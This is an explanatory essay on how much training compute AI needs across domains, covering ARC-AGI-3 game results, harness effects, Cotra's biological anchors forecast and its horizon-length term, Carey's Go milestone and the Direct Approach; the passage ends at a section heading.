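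François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies raises a fairness problem, but that he can accept it if the settings and costs are reported clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted scores. The standard score is better for ranking models, but the adapted score is better for comparing compute because people also remember their earlier reasoning.

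### Reading the grid

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a picture, while the models receive a long list of symbols. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this matters by rebuilding five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The preview version of the same model had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark.

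The text versions aren't exact copies, because some of the puzzles are spatial. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently explore an unfamiliar game, infer its goal and make a plan when the game's state was easy to read, so it's hard to blame its launch score on a general inability to learn by acting.

The Foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, although it received the grid in the same format in both cases. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its record of past screens. Code can find an object or compare two grids exactly, so the code may have done the spatial work that the model did badly.

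### Human help and practice on similar games

A harness can also contain its designers' insight into the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, up from 13.3%, with no change to its weights. The researchers reran games that had scored below 80% at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat.

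Success on the public games may not carry over to other games. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in another public game with or without the Duke harness. The harness's designers had worked from three of the games, and it helped in only some of the rest. The Foundation therefore keeps purpose-built harnesses off its official leaderboard.

Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark by having it invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the correct solutions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the code. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training harder, but a high score doesn't show how many invented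 games a model practised on. If it practised on many, the test games were more familiar to it than they seem, and some of its training compute should be counted as practice for them.

### The compute used during play

General models may use a lot of inference compute in these games. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. If a dollar buys very roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP of rented chip time, Astra used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per game, since OpenAI's prices also cover its other costs. That upper limit is about as much compute as it took to train BERT-Large, and about 15,000 times as much as the 2015 DQN used to learn an Atari game from scratch.

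DQN needed 38 days' worth of play for each game, whereas Astra learned from about as many actions as a person takes. The general model uses computation in place of experience. It does some of that computation in advance, during training, and the rest during the game.

Inference can take much less compute. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) adapted and compressed an openly available model with 176 billion parameters and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system had one graphics card and nine hours. Even at a sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would have used only about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the games together. Frieder designed the system for this benchmark, so the result is better evidence of how little compute playing requires than of general ability.

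### What it costs to add a game

Astra was not trained on the private games it played, so the extra training compute for each game was zero. The total was all the compute used to train Astra. Neither figure measures how much training compute a game requires, for the same reason that neither BERT's fine-tuning compute nor all of its pretraining compute measures how much SQuAD requires.

OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft agent, described in *Video PreTraining*, allows a more precise comparison because its training had separate stages. Online videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their key presses, and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online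 video, which OpenAI used to train a second network to predict what the players would do next.

That network could chop wood and craft planks and a crafting table. After fine-tuning on early-game play, it also made wooden and stone tools. OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes to make. The network made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent with the same rewards but no video training earned almost no reward, because random key presses rarely complete even the first step. Pretraining reduced the compute needed to learn the game chiefly by solving this exploration problem.

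The video stage ran for nine days on 720 V100s, or about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP at 30% utilisation. The reinforcement learning stage ran for six days on 80 GPUs, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if those were also V100s. It therefore added about 7% to the compute, not counting the processors that ran Minecraft.

| What the comparison counts | Minecraft agent (FLOP) | BERT-Large on SQuAD (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
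| Extra compute for the task | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 8,000 |
| Total compute | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 80 |

Comparing only the extra compute makes Minecraft look 100 times more demanding, relative to SQuAD, than comparing the totals does. Even the totals aren't minimum requirements, since DreamerV3 later learned to collect diamonds from scratch, without any human video.

When training starts from a general language model, tasks share much more of the total compute. In 2025, DeepMind built SIMA 2 by training a Gemini model to play many three-dimensional games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 came much closer to human success rates than DeepMind's earlier agent, including in games it hadn't trained on, and kept Gemini's core reasoning ability. During pretraining, Gemini had already learned to understand instructions and everyday objects. Each new game therefore needs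 less training of its own, but the total for the first game includes the compute used to train the language model.

### Does the gap last?

The speed of the rise is strong evidence against a large, permanent difference in required compute. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it roughly doubled between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March and GPT-6 Astra's release in September. A new generation of models can exceed that trend, perhaps by a factor of ten. But if new games had needed 1,000 times as much training compute as the models had in March, no company could have supplied it by September. The results with older models are more direct evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved enormously without further training.

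General models reached human level later in games than in language tasks. GPT-4 reached the top 10% on a simulated bar exam in 2023, three years before any general model could match an average adult at ARC-AGI-3 on the official leaderboard. Companies had more text than recorded play, and more customers for answers than for game-playing, so the delay may reflect their priorities. It may also mean that learning by acting requires training that text can't supply, such as practice at long tasks with tools, which newer models get much more of. Developers don't publish how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't separate these explanations.

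Weaker models still do much better on static puzzles than on games. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9%, but 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at inferring rules from examples is evidently not enough to do well at the games. The list doesn't include the harness each model used, so memory settings could explain part of the contrast. Frieder's result also suggests that a model far from the frontier can do well with the right software.

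ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether reaching human level in harder games takes more training compute than in language tasks. Its games are short, turn-based and deterministic, and ARC Prize itself says they lack the open-endedness of the real world. A general model that spends hundreds of dollars thinking through a turn-based puzzle would be too slow for a real-time game such as StarCraft, and might need much more training to act well without stopping to think.

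## How did the biological anchors forecast turn task differences into compute?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI means AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, started from the human brain because nobody had trained a general AI whose compute she could look up. Differences between tasks matter a great deal in her forecast because one term in her formula measures how much experience a task requires before the learner gets useful feedback, and the values she considered for that term differ by a factor of a billion.

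### The formula

Cotra's estimate for the brain-based networks she considered most likely is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

She measures experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model gets one subjective second of experience from every three or four words it processes, however fast it runs.

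F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, but she used 10¹⁶ for the model because she thought 2020 network designs were less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters. She assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which makes P about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

A network with P parameters needs K × P^α training samples. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or about two per parameter.

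H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one sample. Cotra defines it as the amount of data a model has to process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked almost at once, while the results of running a company might take years to appear. If H were one subjective second, training would take 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* treats Cotra's report as the first discussion of horizons in AI.

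Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The result is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she thought would cost $200 million in 2020. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10²⁶.)

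### From 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra was more uncertain about H than about anything else in the formula, so she split its possible values into three ranges and gave each a probability.

| Horizon | Range of H | Typical H | Formula with central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
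| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 15% |

The brain, the network and the scaling law are the same in every row. Lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute in the formula by a million. Cotra's medians differ by a factor of ten million because she used a probability distribution for each term instead of a single value.

She put the other 35% of her probability on cases that don't depend on these three ranges. She gave 5% to the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median of 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments, and 10% to the computation performed by all animals with neurons over evolutionary history, with a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another 10% went to a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, a case that also assumes a horizon of years, and the last 10% to the possibility that all these estimates are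 too low.

### Reasons to expect a short horizon

Cotra's main example of short-horizon work is customer service. A developer trains a model to predict text from the web, fine-tunes it on call transcripts, and then improves it using customer ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of the model's training teaches it to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. This is consistent with BERT-Large, whose pretraining took about 1,400 times as much compute as its fine-tuning for SQuAD.

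Quick feedback can also substitute for distant results. Small children brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they could notice any effect on their teeth. Similarly, human raters can reward a model for steps they expect to help later. AlphaZero's search provides quick feedback without people by giving the network a better move to imitate.

A task may also include long-horizon skills that take very few samples to learn. Cotra imagines an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and also to discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Suppose controlling the body takes a million samples of one step each, and learning the direction takes 100 samples of 10,000 steps. The average horizon is

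(1,000,000 × 1 + 100 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000,100 ≈ 2 steps

even though one part of the task has a horizon of 10,000. Her real example is OpenAI Five, which trained with a horizon of about two minutes although games of Dota 2 last far longer. Its fast combat made up for weaker strategy.

### Reasons to expect a long one

Cotra estimated that GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and in 2020 it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. People learn new skills from far less experience. Cotra thought a transformative model would also need to learn this efficiently, because it would have to work in jobs or fields of research that its training data barely covered.

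Learning algorithms had not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades, so Cotra doubted that researchers could directly design one as efficient as a person. She expected that training would instead have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, a process called meta-learning. Developers can tell which of two models learns better only by letting both learn something difficult and comparing the results. In evolution, that comparison took place over animal generations, which lasted months or years, so she used that length as the default horizon for this ability.

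Such training would be more like playing a game than reading. Cotra describes a population of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years.

Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If only 1% of the samples have a horizon of a year, the average is almost four days. Cotra also tried a model with ten horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the one before. A fixed share of the samples goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. Nobody has measured this share for any job, and lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

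### Can anyone measure a horizon length?

Under Cotra's definition, the horizon depends on how big the change to the model is and how sure the developer wants to be that it helped, so a task has no single horizon. It is also unclear whether the horizon describes the task or the training. GPT-3 learned by predicting one token at a time, which suggests a horizon of one token, but someone who asks it for a summary will judge the whole summary, which suggests a horizon of hundreds of tokens. A horizon that describes the training can't explain why some tasks are harder than others for the same model, and one that describes the task is a poor guide to compute whenever most of the training is on something else.

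*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, concludes that the idea is hard to use for numerical forecasts. It estimates that running a company could have a horizon up to eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole on one's hand. Multiplying compute by that factor would almost certainly overestimate the compute needed, because a developer can do most of the training on shorter tasks and finish with a little practice on the long one. Someone learning to run a company also gets much of her feedback within hours or days.

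Experiments could settle the question for a particular task, but they are hard to do well. Experienced teams at first got even the scaling exponent for language wrong, and measuring a horizon requires equally careful work on each task.

Despite the criticism, the horizon makes sense in simple cases. If someone inserted a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game, an agent would presumably need twice as many frames to learn it. For models trained in stages, the Epoch AI researcher suggests estimating the compute for each stage from its own horizon and adding up the results, but had not tested this. The same researcher accepts Cotra's wide range as a workable approach but would lean towards the short end, because developers have repeatedly found ways to turn long-horizon tasks into short-horizon ones. The criticism therefore weakens attempts to assign a precise horizon to a job more than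 it weakens Cotra's use of a broad distribution.

### If only part of the compute grows with the horizon

Cotra's formula makes compute proportional to the horizon length, H. In the digit-labelling experiments by Hilton and colleagues, the number of samples was instead a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon length. According to a comment on *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, this lowers the expected compute for long horizons, compared with simple proportionality.

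The reduction could be large. In digit labelling, raising the horizon from 1 step to 256 multiplied compute by only 2.5 for a network of 100,000 parameters, so the fixed part used as much compute as about 170 steps of horizon. If the same were true of general AI, and one step took one subjective second, a horizon of a year would multiply compute by about 190,000 instead of 32 million. Cotra's long-horizon median would fall from 10³⁸ to about 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP, and her medium-horizon median from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 2 × 10³².

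Those figures are unreliable because digit labelling is much too simple a task, and rare rewards should increase the number of samples a real task needs. The comment therefore makes no overall recommendation to raise or lower estimates. The experiments do support two of Cotra's assumptions, according to the comment, since compute for reinforcement learning also followed a power law in model size and the multiplier differed greatly between tasks.

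### What a factor of 2,000 would do to the date

If general AI resembled a domain that needs 2,000 times as much training, the ratio that Hilton and colleagues highlight, Cotra's estimate would increase by 3.3 orders of magnitude. Her short-horizon median would rise from 10³¹ to 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, almost the same as her medium-horizon median.

The delay depends on how fast effective compute grows, which is the FLOP available for a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts the growth at 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold. At 10.7-fold a year, a 2,000-fold gap takes about three years to close.

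| Assumption about general AI | Extra training | Delay at 3.6-fold a year | Delay at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Dota 2, not digit labelling (same network size) | 2,000 times | 5.9 years | 3.2 years |
| Like Dota 2, not language (same network size) | 190–275 times | 4.1–4.4 years | 2.2–2.4 years |
| Like StarCraft, not SuperGLUE (adjusted for date) | 2.1–4.5 times | 0.6–1.2 years | 0.3–0.6 years |
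| Horizon of a year, not 32 seconds | 1 million times | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |

The ratio of 2,000 compares Dota 2 with labelling digits, so forecasters can't use it to estimate what would change if general AI resembles games instead of language. The two ratios that compare games with language are much smaller, and both are uncertain. On this evidence, choosing games over language would move the forecast date back by between a few months and two and a half years at the faster growth rate.

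These delays also depend on growth continuing at the same pace. Part of that growth comes from companies spending more on each training run, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that Cotra capped the cost of a run at 1% of the largest economy's output.

### The largest training runs so far

In December 2026, Our World in Data listed GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4 and, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, more than 50 million times the compute of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025.

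Some runs may have been larger, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest. An unofficial estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and projects about 2 × 10²⁸ for a model in 2028. *My picture of the present in AI* derives a similar figure for Mythos from hardware. About 200,000 H100 chips, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, could perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak, so three months at 40% utilisation would come to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

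Astra's total is about one ten-thousandth of Cotra's short-horizon median. But her figures assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison has to allow for six years of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Astra's compute in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Compared with the short-horizon median of 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 700 times below |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁹ | 15 times below |
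| 10-fold | 9 × 10³² | 90 times above |

With threefold progress, if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon median about a year after Astra, the medium-horizon median after four and a half years, and the long-horizon median after about eight.

Models already solve research-level mathematics problems with compute this far below the median. That doesn't show that 10³¹ FLOP was too high, because Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train a model that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, and no model has done that. She also expected AI to be very useful well before it became transformative. Astra is clearer evidence against the anchor based on one human lifetime. Assuming threefold progress, its training used about 70 times that anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP, yet Astra hasn't transformed the economy.

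Cotra's video game example is easier to check. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the amount she thought would be enough to learn a new game as quickly as a person does. No general model matched the average adult on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard until 2026. Astra, which did much better than the average adult, used almost 50 times her estimate. Adjusted to 2020 algorithms, that is about 30,000 times her estimate if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. The ARC-AGI-3 games are easier in one respect, since people usually finish an attempt in minutes and Cotra assumed an hour. However, OpenAI trained Astra for many other purposes, and earlier models failed partly because of the harness. A model trained only to learn new games might need far less compute, so her estimate could still be right.

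### METR's time horizon measures something else

Cotra's effective horizon length is easily confused with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Effective horizon length is the amount of experience in one training sample. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model can have a time horizon of hours even if almost all its training consisted of predicting the next token.

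Cotra's short-horizon ("seconds") anchor predicts what would happen if someone trained a brain-sized network on short samples, with a median estimate of 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms. Assuming threefold progress, no known training run had used that much by February 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that models could by then do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. It concludes that the anchor is ruled out, but that doesn't follow without a training run of that size.

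If anything, the growth of METR's time horizons is evidence for short training horizons, because it suggests that skills learned from quick feedback can carry over to long tasks. But newer models also train by reinforcement learning on long problems, so some of the improvement may come from longer training horizons.

A forecaster can't convert METR's time horizons into training compute either. Astral Codex Ten notes that the trend steepened around 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering. AI Futures Project also points out that people keep improving at a hard task when they spend longer on it, while a model's score levels off if the task is beyond its horizon.

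### Most of the error was in algorithmic progress

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Her model gave about an 8% chance by 2030 and 47% by 2050, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten considers that date no longer plausible, and most forecasts it now takes seriously fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But this compares her forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong.

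According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Cotra's forecast was off mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the retrospective puts the actual factor at 3.0. This difference accounts for a factor of 2.3 in her threefold error in the yearly growth of effective compute. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she had left out. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close. When John Crox put updated figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the predicted date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

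A small error in the yearly growth rate matters so much because the forecast spans about 12 orders of magnitude, from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. Effective compute takes 22 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, but only 12 years at 10.7-fold. This ten-year difference is larger than the delay from any domain comparison in the sensitivity table. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely change the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

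Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on the study by Hernandez and Brown, using its result that the compute needed for image recognition fell about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a result that nobody has achieved.

The same study found that the compute needed for translation fell almost fourfold a year. If Cotra had used that rate without reducing it, her effective compute would have grown about 11-fold a year, very close to the figure in the retrospective. The choice of domain therefore affected her forecast through the speed of progress as well as horizon length. But the translation figure compares only a few systems over three years, and some later estimates of progress in language models are much lower. At 1.57-fold progress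 a year, with the same growth in actual compute, effective compute would grow 5.7-fold a year and take 16 years to cover the 12 orders of magnitude.

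## What other routes lead from separate domains to an estimate for general AI?

Cotra's formula starts from the human brain and uses the horizon to allow for differences between tasks. Other forecasters start from existing systems or from text alone. If games need more compute than language, that can change their estimates a hundredfold or not at all, depending on how they combine the domains.

### One scale for animals and machines

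The simplest method ignores domains and ranks every system by the total compute behind it. For a neural network this is its training compute, and for an animal it is the computation its brain performs while it learns over a lifetime. Supporters of this method argue that the total predicts how capable a system is. In round numbers, the scale looks like this:

| System | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
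| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| DQN (Atari) | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

The figures for brains could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The human figure is one-thousandth of Cotra's adjusted median for one human lifetime.

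The method works best when it compares a model with the part of the brain that does the same task. CLIP, an OpenAI model that recognises images, took about 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly what a monkey's visual cortex performs. Supporters of the method rate CLIP's vision between a monkey's and a person's. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure for the brain's language areas.

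Vision takes up about a tenth of most brains, and the cortex has much the same structure throughout. Supporters of the brain comparison infer that language, movement and navigation need similar amounts of compute to vision. If so, no domain needs much more compute than another to reach human level, and general AI needs about ten times as much compute as a single domain.

Comparing unlike abilities is much harder. Supporters place the Minecraft agent near a cat or a raven, and argue that no cat could learn to craft diamond tools even if its brain were wired to the controls. Critics answer that Minecraft is far less varied than the real world and that the agent may have memorised common human strategies. Nobody has a test that both the agent and the animals could take, so the agent's place in the ranking can't be disproved and is therefore no evidence for the theory.

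A similar dispute followed *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 essay that puts AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird, based on the number of neurons in the bird's cortex. One reader objected that blackbirds are far more impressive because they act in the real world and can't practise on millions of games first. The author replied that training a network resembles evolution, and that the trained network corresponds to the animal. But if training resembles evolution, a fair total for the blackbird should include its ancestors' computation, just as a fair total for AlphaZero includes self-play, and the scale above leaves evolution out.

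Specialised systems also don't fit the ranking. Pluribus beat elite poker players after training with 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the total for a honey bee. Supporters can reasonably reply that both breadth and skill require compute, so a narrow program may need little. But in that case, total compute can't be used to predict how well a system will do in any one domain.

The largest training runs have exceeded the figure for a whole human brain since 2023. Supporters had expected AI as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, because they thought better algorithms would follow the hardware after a delay. The length of that delay is a separate guess that can't be derived from the scale.

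### Three hundred years of Go

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when the largest training runs would pass amounts of compute that might be enough for general AI. One such amount is the compute needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood. Estimates for simulating a brain range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second. At the median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, simulating 18 years takes 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

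AI systems usually need more practice than people, so Carey added a milestone based on Go. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it overtook the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. At an hour per game, without breaks, a person would need 285 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for that long takes

10¹⁸ × 285 × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

or 16 times as much as a childhood.

This calculation assumes that general AI would need about as much experience as Go. The same method gives wildly different answers when it starts from other systems:

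| System | Experience in training | Brain simulation for that long (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BBF, one Atari game | 2 hours | 7 × 10²¹ |
| DQN (2015), one Atari game | 38 days | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| AlphaGo Zero | 285 years | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-3 | About 3,000 years of text | 9 × 10²⁸ |

By this measure, language takes ten times as much training compute as Go, although GPT-3 learned far more than one skill. BBF's two hours of experience is not a plausible estimate of what general AI needs. An estimate based on Go is more plausible, mainly because Go is a harder game.

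Carrying over a ratio also gives a different estimate from carrying over the number of years. If a Go professional needs 10,000 hours of play, which is 14 months without a break, AlphaGo Zero needed 250 times as much practice. If general AI needed 250 times as much experience as an 18-year-old has had, it would need 4,500 years, 16 times Carey's milestone.

Carey thought that general AI could arrive before or after the Go milestone. The milestone may be too low because general intelligence has to cover more situations than Go does. It may be too high because AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game, and because simulating a brain probably takes more computation than the brain's thinking does. He adds that the original AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, needed about a tenth as many games. But the passage he quotes supports a smaller reduction. It describes 160,000 human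 games followed by 10,000 batches of 128 self-play games, or about 1.4 million games, which is a little over half of AlphaGo Zero's 2.5 million.

Carey expected the largest runs to pass the childhood milestone by about the start of 2022 if compute kept growing tenfold a year, but it grew more slowly. GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the childhood milestone and about a tenth of the Go milestone. *On AI and Compute* proposes a lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, based on the useful computation the brain does rather than the compute needed to simulate it. That lowers the Go milestone to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of what Astra used.

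The essay also warns that board games are probably the ideal case for learning by self-play, because a program can play them very quickly. Nobody can run a company millions of times to find out which strategies work. In domains like that, knowing how much practice a Go program needed may be little help in working out how a system could learn at all.

### Garfinkel's reply

Carey was responding to OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Many people took this as a sign that powerful AI was close. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that it could just as well be a sign that powerful AI was far off. If the same achievements had taken more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. He notes that in other fields, rising research spending with steady results is usually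 a reason for pessimism.

Garfinkel accepts that a threshold argument like Carey's could support the optimistic view, but only if a forecaster can estimate the compute needed to match the brain without relying on recent AI progress, show that this compute will be available before spending hits its limits, and show that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people do. He thinks it is very difficult to do all three convincingly. The Go milestone is an attempt at the third, and it assumes that one board game is a good guide to other tasks.

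*On AI and Compute* replies that people can't measure AI's capability precisely, so they could also respond to the news about compute by raising their estimate of what AI can already do. Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon and leave people underwhelmed, but the largest training runs have since grown several thousandfold and AI systems have become far more capable, which favours the optimists on this point.

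His reasoning about returns still holds, and it applies to comparisons between domains. Counting self-play makes AlphaGo Zero's compute total about 350 times higher. Anyone who switches to the higher figure should lower their estimate of the return on compute in Go by that factor, but should not raise their estimate of AI's skill at Go.

### Writing that passes for a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use language alone in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much training a model needs before an expert can't tell its writing from a person's. They assume that a model that can write new research papers indistinguishable from real ones is at least as competent as the researchers who wrote the real papers.

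The calculation starts from the model's loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, called the excess loss, reflects differences between the model's predictions and human writing. It is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model's writing from a person's, measured as the natural logarithm of the change in the odds.

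Suppose the judge begins at even odds and stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way. She is right nine times out of ten, so the evidence she has gathered by then averages 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. Real judges miss much of the evidence, and need more text by a factor called the slowdown. This gives

tokens needed to tell the difference ≈ slowdown × 1.76 ÷ excess loss

If a research paper is 5,600 tokens long, roughly the average, and the slowdown is 53, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.017. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues then gives about 10³¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's short-horizon median. The model would have about 4 × 10¹³ parameters and train on 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, which would take one person roughly 300 million years to read.

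The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Compute grows as about the 6.5th power of the length of text, so doubling the length multiplies the compute by 90. The slowdown of 53 is the median from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and the middle 70% of the poll's distribution runs from about 10 to 290. Across that range, the compute changes by more than nine orders of magnitude, about as much as it does across the full range of horizons in Cotra's forecast.

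Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper limit, because a system can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program may play moves no human would choose and still win. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model from another grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the model should play at about grandmaster level, but a program using much less compute might play just as well in its own style.

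Epoch AI allows for this by moving its estimates 5/7 of the way from 10²⁵ FLOP to the limit on a logarithmic scale, so a limit of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. Its 2023 model, with default assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

### What text leaves out

The Direct Approach has no separate term for games, so a gap between games and language can't affect its answer. This is reasonable if text captures enough of the skills that matter. A research paper describes the method and the result but usually omits most of the failed attempts, and a robot can't learn from it how hard to grip a test tube. A model could write a paper that fools an expert without being able to do the experiment.

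Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* discusses this limit in terms of the transfer gap, roughly what a model still lacks however much pretraining it gets. The gap seems small between language tasks, since large models do well on many of them with little extra training. It may be large between simulated and real robots, and few researchers have tried to measure it. Some essential tasks may also depend on scarce data, in which case more compute won't help much.

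The same article points out that people can do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely from home. Text may be a good enough guide to much of that work, so an estimate based only on language could be about right for AI that transforms the economy but too low for AI that can do everything people do.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing its upper limits with the compute that successful programs used. This would show whether the limits are too high by a similar factor in different domains. If the limit for Go were a million times too high and the limit for reading only ten times too high, the method couldn't be used to compare the compute needed for Go and reading.

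### A line of tasks from easy to hard

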